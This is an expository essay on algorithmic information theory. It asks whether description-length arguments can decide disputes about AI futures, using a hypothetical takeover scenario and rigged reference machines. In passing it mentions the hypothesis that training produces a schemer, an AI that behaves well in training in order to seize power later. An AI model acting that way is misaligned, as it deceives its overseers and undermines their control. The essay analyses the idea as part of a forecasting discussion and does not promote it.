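# Can description-length arguments settle disagreements about which AI futures are likely?

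## Description length, universal machines and the universal prior

People sometimes defend a forecast about the future of artificial intelligence on the ground that it is simple. A description-length argument makes that defence precise. It measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of its shortest description, and gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions higher probability. The mathematics comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in an object as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

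Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, have read the same papers but disagree about the scenario "AI systems take over by 2040". (A scenario is a described AI future that many different detailed histories would make true.) Anna expects it, while Ben expects decades of gradual adoption with people still in charge. Neither can persuade the other, so Anna argues that her scenario is more likely because it is simpler. She says it needs only that very capable systems pursue goals of their own, while Ben's needs a long run of good laws, technical fixes and luck. Ben answers that nothing could be simpler than his future, because it just continues the present.

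To get further, they need a way to measure description length that doesn't just reflect their preferred vocabularies, and a rule for converting differences in length into odds.

Arguments similar to Anna's appear in debates about AI risk, though most are about something narrower than a whole future. Some writers argue that training may well produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for its own goals. Their reason is that a schemer can have a very simple goal. Others argue that human values take a lot of information to specify, so an AI system is unlikely to end up with them by default. Critics of elaborate forecasts point out that every further detail a story needs makes the whole story less probable.

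### Programs as descriptions

Ordinary language is poorly suited to measuring description length. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two short phrases. "One thousand 9s in a row" describes exactly one number, while "a random thousand digit number" is about as short but fits a huge range of numbers, so it doesn't completely describe any of them. A usable description must identify a single object and allow someone with no insight to reconstruct it. Computer programs meet both conditions.

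The standard model of a computer in this field is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite list of rules. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any other, because it takes that machine's encoded rules and input and produces the same output. Python, Java and Lisp are universal, and so is the video game Minecraft (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). The reference machine is the universal machine, or programming language, that people agree to use for writing and measuring their descriptions.

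The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x. Numbers, texts and scientific theories can also have a complexity, once we choose how to encode them as strings.

Bédard's example is the first ten billion decimal digits of π. The digits look statistically patternless, and coding them one at a time, at four bits a digit, takes 40 billion bits, but a short program that computes π takes hardly any. Most strings can't be shortened this way, because there are far more strings than short programs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most a fraction 2^(m−n) of the strings of n bits have a program of m bits or fewer, so at most one string in 1,024 can be shortened by ten bits.

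K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). But no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above some large number B. That program would be far shorter than B bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above B.

The reader of a description often already has some information. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program for x when the machine receives y as free input. If x consists of one long, complicated passage repeated many times, K(x) is large because the program has to contain the passage. If y is that passage, K(x|y) is small because the program only needs to copy y the right number of times. If y has nothing to do with x, K(x|y) is about the same as K(x). For Anna and Ben, the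 natural choice of y is whatever they both already know.

### From lengths to probabilities

A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. The universal prior gives a description of n bits the weight 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight.

The programs must form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Without this restriction, the weights could add up to infinity. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, each length would contribute a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set. A machine that reads from left to right can stop at the last bit of each one without needing an end marker, and their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. By Kraft's inequality, the total weight of a prefix-free set never exceeds 1.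 The restriction is minor, since real programming languages already mark where a program begins and ends. K(x) here always means the length of the shortest prefix-free program for x.

Bédard illustrates the link between length and probability with an eight-horse race. The favourite wins with probability 1/2, the next three horses with 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the four outsiders with 1/64 each. Someone who has to report the winners of many such races in as few bits as possible should give the favourite a codeword of one bit, the next three horses two, three and four bits, and each outsider six. The best length is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability. The favourite's codeword is five bits shorter than an outsider's because the favourite is 2^5 = 32 times as likely to win.

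The universal prior derives probabilities from description lengths, the reverse of the racecourse example, where the probabilities determine the lengths. Most of the philosophical trouble comes from this reversal, because a different way of assigning lengths would have produced different probabilities. As Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, calling something simple is relative to a particular measure of description length, just as calling it probable is relative to a particular probability distribution.

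The universal prior comes in two forms. In one, each hypothesis h gets the weight

2^-K(h).

A hypothesis can be anything a program can compute, including a theory that gives only probabilities for what will happen. Rathmanner and Hutter present the universal prior as reconciling two old maxims. It gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, following Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, and the most weight to the simplest, following William of Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation.

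The other form defines the probability of x as the chance that the reference machine outputs x when a fair coin toss determines each bit it reads. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n, so the probability of x is the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p that output x, not only the shortest.

A toy machine with four programs shows how the two forms compare. Program 0 outputs A, 10 outputs B, 110 also outputs A, and 111 runs forever. The shortest program for A has one bit and the shortest for B has two, so the weights 2^-K are 1/2 and 1/4, and the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A. If the bits are chosen at random, the machine outputs A with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 and B with probability 1/4, so the odds are 2.5 to 1. The remaining 1/8 is the probability of the program that never stops, and such programs are why the probabilities in this theory often add up to less than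 1.

On a real universal machine, the gap between the two forms is bounded, even though a long string might have many programs only slightly longer than its shortest one. By the coding theorem, which Bédard proves in full, the random-bits probability of x is at least 2^-K(x) and at most c times that, with the same constant c for every x. For prediction, researchers use a close variant that counts all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that y comes next is then the weight of x followed by y, divided by the weight of x.

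The random-bits form also offers a kind of derivation of the preference for short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter start from complete indifference, treating all strings of some fixed length as equally probable. For example, there are 1,024 strings of length ten. A three-bit program begins 128 of them, because the remaining seven bits, which the machine never reads, can take any values. A five-bit program begins only 32. The shorter program is therefore four times as probable, without anyone having assumed a preference for brevity directly. The result still depends on the choice of machine and on the decision to be indifferent over its input strings rather than over something else.

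### What a bit is worth

If the complexities of two hypotheses differ by n bits, the simpler one has prior odds of 2^n to 1 over the other. We can call this n bits of odds, using the base-2 logarithm of the odds ratio. The last column of the table is calculated as if the two hypotheses were the only candidates.

| Difference in bits | Odds for the simpler hypothesis | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
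| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |

Evidence can also be measured in bits. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the evidence, and multiplying odds means adding bits. If, for illustration, Anna's hypothesis has a complexity of 300 bits and Ben's has 310, Anna's starts ten bits ahead. An observation that is 16 times as probable on Ben's hypothesis as on Anna's then adds four bits in favour of his. Anna's is still six bits ahead, which means odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98.5 per cent if there is no third possibility.

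There are usually many more than two possibilities. The prior weights in this example, 2^-300 and 2^-310, are both tiny, and their ratio doesn't determine how probable either hypothesis is once all the others are considered. The odds are also very sensitive to program length. A character takes up eight bits in the common ASCII code, so one superfluous character in a program changes the odds by a factor of 256. Anyone who wants to use these numbers to settle a disagreement has to count bits very exactly.

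### The invariance theorem

Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, trace the 2^-n rule to a November 1960 report by the American researcher Ray Solomonoff. For prediction, he wanted a single prior that could replace the actual one whenever somebody applied Bayes's rule, and the measure of complexity was a by-product. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set out several versions of the idea, with few rigorous results. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov arrived at the same measure independently while working on information and randomness, as did Gregory Chaitin, and it is now usually called Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the universal prior rigorous in the early 1970s, and Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives Levin most of the credit for the prefix-free version of complexity.

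Solomonoff's report of 1960 already dealt with the obvious objection, that a program can be short in one language and long in another. The answer is the invariance theorem. Write K_U(x) for the complexity of x on reference machine U, and K_V(x) for its complexity on reference machine V. Then there is a number c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that for every string x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

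The proof uses an interpreter r that runs U's programs on V. Given r followed by any program p for U, V outputs whatever U outputs on p. If p is the shortest program for x on U, then r followed by p produces x on V, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length(r). Similarly, an interpreter s that runs V's programs on U gives K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length(s), and c is the larger of the two lengths.

The compiler length is the number of bits one machine needs to imitate another. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the argument with Java and Lisp, where a single pair of translators, one in each direction, works for every string. The invariance theorem also holds for conditional complexity, and it limits how much the universal prior can vary between machines. If complexities differ by at most c bits, the weights 2^-K differ by at most a factor of 2^c.

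The proof requires that the interpreter can take the original program bit for bit. Bédard describes a perverse universal machine that accepts a program only as a row of 1s whose length is the number the program encodes. A 20-bit program then becomes a row of more than a million 1s, and no fixed allowance covers the difference. This machine is universal but unfit to be a reference machine, while Java and Lisp don't have this defect.

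Bédard grants that the constant may be large and calls it irrelevant for long enough strings. That is fair when x can grow without limit, but Anna and Ben are comparing two particular hypotheses, and the theorem sets no upper limit on c.

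## What it means for an AI scenario to have a description length

Kolmogorov complexity applies to single strings, but "AI systems take over by 2040" is true in a huge number of possible histories. The takeover might come in 2031 or 2039, through persuasion, fraud or force, with different companies building the systems and different people in government. Ben's future of gradual adoption is just as broad. Anna and Ben have to agree on what they are describing before they can compare description lengths, even if they accept the same reference machine.

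Suppose a history is a string that records what happens in the world up to the end of 2040, at some agreed level of detail. A scenario is then a set of histories, or an "event" in probability theory. Its "description length" could mean the length of the sentence that names the set, or the length of the shortest program that outputs some history in the set. Both are easy to confuse with the set's total weight, which is the sum of 2^-length(p) over every program p that outputs a history in the set.

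Only the total weight behaves like a probability. Each program that stops outputs one history, which either fits the scenario or doesn't, so the weights of a scenario and its negation add up to the weight of all histories. Dividing each weight by that sum gives two numbers that add up to 1. The lengths of shortest programs don't add up this way, because the shortest program for "a takeover by force or by fraud" is the shorter of the shortest programs for the two cases, however many histories the other case adds.

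### The length of the sentence

*Occam's Razor* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The sentence is short because the listener already knows the word "witch", which stands for some extraordinary claims. We could shorten it further by agreeing that "Fnord" means the whole sentence, but the speaker would first have to tell the listener about that agreement, so the explanation would be no simpler.

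Yudkowsky's other example is lightning. An angry god is much easier to explain to a person than Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, because people have a built-in vocabulary for anger but not for calculus. But a computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind.

Blaming a witch also doesn't shorten the description of what happened. Someone who has seen the sequence 0101010101 and blames a witch still has to say that she made it come out 0101010101, so the accusation only makes the message longer. One commenter objected that a witch might be more likely to produce a regular sequence than an irregular one. Yudkowsky replied that the message would then contain the accusation, a program for the regularity and the remaining data, and would be shorter without the accusation.

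Yudkowsky is discussing explanations of past observations, but the point about labels applies equally to forecasts. Anna's phrase "goals of their own" stands for something that would take a lot of code to write out, and so does "the present" in Ben's claim that his future just continues the present.

Sentence length wouldn't be a guide to probability even if every label were spelled out. "The first child born in Oslo in 2040 to parents who met on a train will be a girl" is a long sentence with a probability of about one half. "Every coin tossed in 2040 will land heads" is short and practically certain to be false. If A, B, C and D are independent conditions that each have probability 1/2, then "A and B and C and D" has probability 1/16 and "A or B or C or D" has probability 15/16, though the two are almost equally long. A short phrase can also pick out a single history with negligible weight,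 such as "the first history in alphabetical order whose complexity exceeds a billion bits".

### A scenario and its negation

We can replace the sentence with a test program, which is more exact. The program reads a history and prints 1 if it contains a takeover and 0 if it doesn't. The length of the shortest such program is a good measure of how hard the scenario is to define. But "no takeover" then has nearly the same length as "takeover", because swapping the two outputs takes only a few extra bits.

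We can't use 2^-length as the probability of a scenario. If the test for a takeover takes 1,000 bits and the test for no takeover takes 1,001, both weights are tiny, but the probabilities have to add up to 1. Rescaling the weights gives 2/3 for takeover and 1/3 for no takeover. But every scenario whose negation takes one extra bit would also get 2/3, including the one in which every coin lands heads. Treating "people are still in charge" as the basic scenario and adding the extra bit to its negation would also reverse the result.

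A theorem about logical sentences has the same symmetry. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a way to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The probabilities act as market prices, and the central requirement is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk. If κ is the length of the shortest program that prints a sentence, the sentence's long-run probability is at least C × 2^-κ unless the axioms disprove it, and at most 1 − C × 2^-κ unless the axioms prove it, where C is the same positive constant for all sentences.

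The complexity of a sentence thus limits how close its probability can get to 0 or 1, and the limit is the same at both ends. If C were 1, a 20-bit sentence could have any probability from about one in a million to about 999,999 in a million. A shorter sentence has a narrower range, but its brevity doesn't move its probability towards either end.

### The simplest history and the total weight

Comparing the simplest history that includes a takeover with the simplest one that doesn't avoids this problem, because the two may differ greatly in complexity. But the comparison can still give the wrong answer.

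A toy machine has seven programs. Program 00 outputs the only history in which people stay in charge. Programs 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111 each output a different history in which AI systems take over. No program is the beginning of another, and the weights add up to 1.

| | People stay in charge | AI systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Histories that fit | 1 | 6 |
| Shortest program | 2 bits | 3 bits |
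| Total weight | 1/4 | 6 × 1/8 = 3/4 |

The odds are 3 to 1 in favour of takeover, because there are six takeover histories, each half as probable as the one history in which people stay in charge. Comparing only the simplest history of each kind would give odds of 2 to 1 for people staying in charge, because that history's description is one bit shorter.

In this example each history has exactly one program, but on a real machine each has many. Soares (2022) argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that a measure of simplicity should count them all, and proposes replacing K(x) with the base-2 logarithm of one over the random-bits probability of x.

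With this measure, two 17-bit programs for the same thing together weigh as much as one 16-bit program, and 256 programs of equal length weigh as much as one program eight bits shorter. Soares also considers a case in which the evidence leaves one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. The shortest program predicts a 0, but the total weights are 2/32 for a 0 and 3/32 for a 1, so the probability of a 1 is 60 per cent.

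The proposal is meant to deal with arbitrary choices. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to specify an origin for its coordinates, which takes bits. Any other origin would work equally well and give a program of about the same length. Counting all these programs together cancels out the extra bits. Soares argues that physics is full of choices like this, and that the laws of nature therefore look simpler when we count clusters of programs than when we count only the shortest program.

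Readers replied that specialists already knew this measure, and that by the coding theorem it differs from K(x) by at most a constant. The proof in *The Coding Theorem* (Lang, 2025) shows where the constant comes from. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight each string has received. Each time the total for x passes a new threshold 2^-n, the procedure gives x a new codeword of roughly n bits. There is room for all these codewords because the weights sum to at most 1. A decoder can repeat the procedure to find which string a codeword belongs to, and the constant is essentially the number of bits needed to describe this decoder to the reference machine.

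Soares accepted the bound in a note added to the post but denied that it made the proposal pointless. If the constant were ten bits, the shortest program might still have only about a thousandth of the total weight, with the rest spread over a cluster of longer programs. His answer is fair, since ten bits could easily reverse a comparison like Anna and Ben's.

The bound may not hold for Soares's own examples, which are functions, such as sorting a list. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025), Lang points out that the proof relies on observing each program's output. No general method can establish that two programs give the same answer on every input, so the procedure can't keep its running totals, and Lang expects the theorem to fail for functions. The two measures are also known to differ by more than a constant for infinite strings. Histories that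 end in 2040 are finite strings, so the bound does hold for them.

The coding theorem covers the many programs for one history, but a scenario also combines many histories. In *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, Levin (2014) proves that the simplest strings in a set, which are individually the most probable, can't be negligible compared with all the complicated ones together if a natural or artificial process could generate the set. If the strings in a finite set have a total probability of 2^-i, the set contains a string whose complexity is at most about i bits. The only exceptions are "exotic" sets, which contain a lot of information about which programs eventually stop.

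If we drew strings at random from the universal prior, we would get a member of a set with a weight of 1/1,000 about once in a thousand draws. A list of a few thousand draws would therefore almost certainly contain a member of the set, and given the list, we could identify that member by its position in about a dozen bits. Levin's proof replaces the random draws with a fixed list that contains a member of every such set, except for some exotic ones. *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (2022) contains a similar theorem for the variant of the prior that researchers use for prediction.

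Levin's theorem partly supports comparing only the simplest histories. If the simplest takeover history were thousands of bits longer than the simplest one without a takeover, the total weights would very probably favour Ben too. But the theorem is approximate, with an error that grows with the logarithm of i. When i is 300, that logarithm is about eight bits, or a factor of 256, and the theorem multiplies it by an unspecified constant. In the toy example, a gap of only 2.6 bits between the simplest takeover history and the total weight of all six reverses the conclusion.

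The simplest history is also likely to be very strange. Suppose a program for a history consists of a theory of k bits about how the world works, followed by n bits that fix the results of n coin tosses. There are 2^n such histories, each with a weight of 2^-(k+n), so their total weight is 2^n × 2^-(k+n) = 2^-k, which doesn't depend on the number of tosses. The history with the shortest program is one whose tosses follow an obvious pattern, such as heads every time, because a program can compress a pattern. Comparing the simplest takeover history with the simplest history without a takeover therefore means comparing two very unusual histories.

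It makes more sense to ask what share of the histories under each theory contain a takeover. If the share is 30 per cent, the theory gives takeover a probability of 0.3, however long the theory is. Both scenarios use the same theory, so its length doesn't affect the odds between them. Description length can affect the disagreement only if theories of different lengths give takeover different probabilities. Suppose a 300-bit theory gives takeover a probability of 0.6 and a rival 302-bit theory gives it 0.1. The shorter theory has four times the weight, so the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the theories were equally long, it would be 0.35. Anna would do better to argue that the best short theories of how AI systems behave make a takeover likely than to argue that her scenario is short.

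### Added detail

The familiar warning against detailed stories doesn't depend on any of this. Every history in which AI systems take over after a cyberattack on the power grid is also a history in which AI systems take over, so the more detailed scenario can't be the more probable one. In general

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the last factor is never more than 1. This is the conjunction rule. It holds for every prior, including one that prefers complicated histories, because it concerns only which sets contain which. Estimates of AI risk that multiply the probabilities of several premises apply it repeatedly.

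A scenario's complexity doesn't reliably track how much added detail lowers its probability. Suppose that three of the six takeover histories in the toy example begin with a cyberattack. Adding that detail halves the probability of takeover from 3/4 to 3/8, but the shortest program for a history that fits still has three bits. A longer sentence can also describe a more probable scenario, as when "by 2040" becomes "by 2040 or at any later date". Extra words lower the probability only if they narrow the set of histories that fit.

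The rule follows from a more general law: if A implies B, then A is no more probable than B. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant et al., 2017) points out that this law is very hard to obey. Every mathematical theorem follows from what we already accept, so someone who obeyed the law perfectly could never be unsure whether a theorem was true. When one scenario only adds detail to another, the implication is usually obvious, but a forecaster may easily miss it when the two descriptions use different words.

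The conjunction rule doesn't help Anna and Ben directly, because neither of their scenarios contains the other. If Anna adds a cyberattack to her story, it becomes less probable, but it may still be more probable than Ben's.

People sometimes express the rule by calling the less detailed hypothesis "simpler". *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) calls this "trivial simplicity", because "simpler" here just means "more probable before the evidence". Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish. If 125 of the thousand are men with brown hair and a dog, the hypothesis that the murderer is one of them has a probability of 1/8 and takes three bits. These numbers come entirely from counting townspeople, so the first hypothesis is simpler only in the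 sense that it includes more of them.

Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simpler by some independent measure are more likely to be true. Trivial simplicity is measured by probability itself, so the same statement becomes true by definition, and Carlsmith warns that the two are easy to confuse. If Anna gives takeover a probability of 90 per cent and Ben gives it 10 per cent, its trivial complexity is about 0.15 bits for her and 3.3 bits for him. Neither can use these figures to persuade the other, because the figures only restate what each already believes.

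Carlsmith also separates the simplicity of a hypothesis about training from the simplicity of the algorithm that training produces. "Training produces a schemer" could be probable even if each possible schemer runs a complicated algorithm, because there are many of them and, as in the toy example, their combined probability can exceed that of a single simple case.

### A razor that every prior obeys

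One form of Occam's razor follows from probability theory alone. Any prior over an endless list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, divides a total probability of 1 among them. As we go down the list, the sum of the probabilities so far climbs towards 1. At some point it passes 99 per cent, and all the later hypotheses share less than 1 per cent. The same holds for any other threshold below 100 per cent. If the list runs from simple to complex, hypotheses beyond some level of complexity must be very improbable, even taken together.

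The argument uses only the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, so it works equally well for any other order. If we reversed the first billion entries in the simple-to-complex list, some very complicated hypotheses would come first, and the result would still hold. The argument also doesn't show where the decline begins. A prior that gives 90 per cent to the millionth simplest hypothesis and spreads the rest over all the others is consistent with the result.

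This razor therefore doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses is more probable. Because takeover and no takeover are only two possibilities, any division of probability between them is compatible with it.

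## How far a change of machine can change a comparison

Suppose Anna and Ben each write down an exact theory of how AI systems will behave. On reference machine U, Anna's theory has the shorter program, so it starts with the better odds. Ben would rather use machine V. The invariance theorem limits how much each theory's complexity can change when they switch machines. But the odds depend on the difference between the two complexities, which can change by more than either complexity does, because one can rise while the other falls.

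### The bound for a pair

Let R be the length in bits of the interpreter that runs U's programs on V, and S the length of the one that runs V's programs on U. By the proof of the theorem, for every string x

−S ≤ K_V(x) − K_U(x) ≤ R.

Moving from U to V can therefore add at most R bits to a description and remove at most S. The worst case for Anna is that her theory gets R bits longer while Ben's gets S bits shorter, and the worst case for Ben is the reverse. So

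|[K_V(a) − K_V(b)] − [K_U(a) − K_U(b)]| ≤ R + S.

The gap can shift by up to R + S, the sum of the two compiler lengths. If the gap on U is larger than R + S, Anna's theory has the shorter program on both machines. If it is smaller, the theorem doesn't rule out a reversal. The same argument works for conditional complexity.

Anna needs to know both lengths, because R limits how much longer her own theory can get and S limits how much shorter Ben's can get. For a pair of strings, the argument therefore requires the sum R + S. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses this sum even for a single string, where the larger of the two lengths would be enough.

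Suppose Anna's theory takes 300 bits on U and Ben's takes 320. The 20-bit gap favors Anna's theory by about a million to one. If each interpreter takes 200 bits, Anna's theory could take as many as 500 bits on V and Ben's as few as 120, putting Ben 380 bits ahead. At the other extreme, Anna's could take 100 bits and Ben's 520, putting her 420 bits ahead. She would need a gap of more than 400 bits on U to be sure of staying ahead on V.

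These are limits, and the actual shift may be much smaller. If the shortest way to describe each theory on V is to run its U program through the interpreter, both descriptions get exactly 200 bits longer and the gap is still 20 bits. The gap changes only if V allows a shorter description of at least one of the theories. Two languages with long interpreters could therefore agree about most comparisons, but Anna can't tell from the theorem whether they agree about hers.

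The bound also applies to whole scenarios. Putting the interpreter in front of every program for a takeover history divides their total weight by 2^R, so the weight of takeover on V is at least 2^−R times its weight on U. By the same reasoning in the other direction, it is at most 2^S times its weight on U. The odds between takeover and no takeover can therefore change by a factor of up to 2^(R+S). A probability of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1, or about 1.6 bits, so a bound of 400 bits does not rule out a change of machine reversing those odds.

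A claim such as "Anna's theory is simpler than Ben's" may be true on one universal machine and false on another. Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually regard the choice of machine as insignificant because, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, the theorems they prove hold for every universal machine. That reason needn't apply to a comparison between two particular theories.

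### How long real interpreters are

John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language designed to give Kolmogorov complexity a simple, concrete definition. The language is based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is a function, and its functions are written as strings of bits. Its programs are very short, so it is a good place to look for short compilers.

| Program | Length in bits |
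|---|---|
| Prints an endless string that marks which numbers are prime | 167 |
| Interpreter for binary lambda calculus itself | 232 |
| Interpreter for a version that reads and writes bytes | 355 |
| Interpreter for Brainfuck | 829 |

The 232 bits show how much code it takes to read and run even a tiny language, which is more than it takes to produce all the prime numbers. They are not the length of a compiler between two different machines, because a machine doesn't need an interpreter to run its own programs.

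Brainfuck is a minimal language with eight one-character commands. Tromp wrote a Brainfuck interpreter in the byte version, which shows that the shortest description of anything in that version is at most 829 bits longer than in Brainfuck. Tromp gives no figure for the opposite direction and leaves that interpreter as an exercise. It would probably be longer, since each Brainfuck command does so little. If it also took 829 bits, a comparison would be guaranteed to survive a switch between the two languages only if the gap exceeded 1,658 bits. Someone might find shorter interpreters, which would lower that threshold.

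The number of bits needed to imitate a machine also depends on which machine does the imitating. Binary lambda calculus can interpret itself in 232 bits, but the interpreter that Justine (2022) published for ordinary Linux computers is a file of 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits.

Anna and Ben also have to use the same unit before they compare lengths in two languages. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, multiply the number of symbols in a program by the base-2 logarithm of the size of the alphabet. A Brainfuck command then counts as three bits, because there are eight commands, but it takes up eight bits when stored as an ordinary text character. Ten extra commands would add 30 bits by the first count and 80 by the second, and that 50-bit difference would change the odds by a factor of 2^50.

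Tromp's figures are in line with Kolmogorov's 1965 guess about how much the choice of machine matters. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the dependence on the machine "without explicit arbitrariness", but he supposed that complexities measured on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands (quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff). The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then hardly depend on which of these machines was used.

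A few hundred bits hardly matter for the novel alone, which takes millions of bits even after compression. But suppose two translations each have a complexity of about eight million bits and differ by only 20 bits. A change of machine that shifts each complexity by a few hundred bits, less than a hundredth of a per cent, could still reverse which translation is simpler. A large gap between the complexities would protect the comparison, but long descriptions don't guarantee a large gap.

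### A machine built to favour one description

A machine that produces a large shift is easy to build. Given an old machine U and a chosen string f, we can define a new machine V with two kinds of program. The program 0 prints f. Any other program is a 1 followed by a program p for U, and V does whatever U would do with p.

V can compute everything U can, so it is universal, and its programs still form a prefix-free set. It is also a proper reference machine, because it runs each of U's programs unchanged after the initial 1. On V, f has a complexity of one bit, and every other string has a complexity exactly one bit higher than on U. If f is Ben's 320-bit theory, it takes one bit on V, and Anna's 300-bit theory takes 301. Her theory is 20 bits shorter than his on U but 300 bits longer on V.

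Counting all programs rather than only the shortest one doesn't help Anna. If coin tosses determine the input, the first bit is 0 half of the time, and V then prints f. So f has a probability of at least 1/2, whichever theory it is. If f were a complete history instead of a theory, any scenario that includes it would have more than half of the total weight.

*LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper about the complexity of short sequences, mentions such machines as the most trivial example of how much the choice of machine matters for short strings. Rathmanner and Hutter also accept that for every string there is some universal machine on which its complexity is one bit. They call this a "philosophical nuisance" and compare it to building a long, arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. In their view, a machine biased towards a complex string can't have a short interpreter on an ordinary machine, so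 requiring short interpreters would exclude it.

We can check this by working out the two compiler lengths. V needs only the initial 1 to imitate U, so R = 1. To imitate V, U needs an interpreter that reads one bit. If the bit is 1, the interpreter runs the rest of the input as a program for U. If the bit is 0, it prints f, so it must contain a description of f, and the shortest one takes K_U(f) bits. If the code for reading the bit and choosing between the cases takes another k bits, then S is at most K_U(f) + k.

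S can't be much smaller than that. On U, the interpreter followed by a 0 is itself a program that prints f, so its length plus one is at least K_U(f). Together these give

K_U(f) − 1 ≤ S ≤ K_U(f) + k.

Rathmanner and Hutter are therefore right about complex favourites. Ben would need an interpreter of about a billion bits to rig a machine in favour of one complete history with a complexity of a billion bits, and Anna would notice. But a short favourite needs only a short interpreter. The interpreter for Ben's 320-bit theory takes 320 bits plus k, which could easily be less than the 829 bits for Brainfuck. In that case, anyone who accepts Brainfuck because its interpreter is short has to accept Ben's machine too.

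The example also shows that the bound for a pair is nearly tight, because the gap between f and any rival changes by exactly K_U(f) bits, and R + S exceeds that by at most k + 1 bits.

Ben can overcome a gap of 20 bits without building in his whole theory. He takes only t, the first 21 bits of its shortest program. On his new machine, a 1 followed by p again runs p on U, but a 0 followed by q runs t followed by q on U. The program for his theory shrinks from 320 bits to 300, because it now consists of a 0 and the remaining 299 bits. Anna's takes 301, one bit more than Ben's, unless her theory also has a short program that happens to begin with t. The interpreter for Ben's machine contains the 21 bits of t and a short routine for using them. More generally, shifting a comparison by n bits takes only about n bits of bias in the machine.

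Differences like these can arise even if Anna and Ben didn't choose their languages to favour their own theories. Anna's language might have a ten-bit command for an agent that plans towards a goal, while Ben's needs 400 bits to write out such an agent. A theory about planning agents could then be 390 bits shorter in her language than in his. Ben's language might have a built-in command for continuing a trend, which would shorten his theory in the same way.

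*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) treats a fair compression as the compressed string together with the instructions for decompressing it. Counted this way on U, Ben's one-bit program takes at least 320 bits, because the instructions contain his theory. On this count, the rigged machine only hides the theory's length. But the count takes U as the standard. If Ben measures everything on V, his own machine needs no instructions and the instructions for U take only one bit. The accounting is fair once the two of them agree on a machine, but they are still arguing about which machine to use.

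### Which comes first, the machines or the strings

The rigged machine makes the difference between two machines as large as the favourite's complexity, less one bit. This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem, under which a single constant bounds the difference for every string once the two machines are fixed. Whoever rigs a machine picks the string first, and a more complex favourite needs a different machine, with a larger constant.

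Sterkenburg shows that if we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the difference between the two complexities per bit of string shrinks toward zero. If the constant bounding the total difference is 1,000 bits, the machines can differ by at most a tenth of a bit per bit of string for a string of 10,000 bits, and by at most a millionth for a string of a billion bits. But if we start with a particular string and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything".

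The one-bit machine alone doesn't prove the second statement. If a string has a complexity of 50 bits on U, making it a favourite lowers its complexity by only 49 bits. We can get larger differences by making a string artificially complex. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine that hardly ever prints a row of zeros, so the row appears more complex than any other string of the same length.

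We can build such a machine by making it check its own output. Given a 0 followed by a program p, it runs p on U but prints nothing if the result is the unwanted string. Given m ones followed by p, it runs p without the check. The shortest program for the unwanted string is then m bits longer than on U, where m can be as large as we like, while the shortest program for any other string is only one bit longer.

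Anna and Ben are in the unfavourable case because they are arguing about the machine after writing down their theories, and each knows which theory a given language would help.

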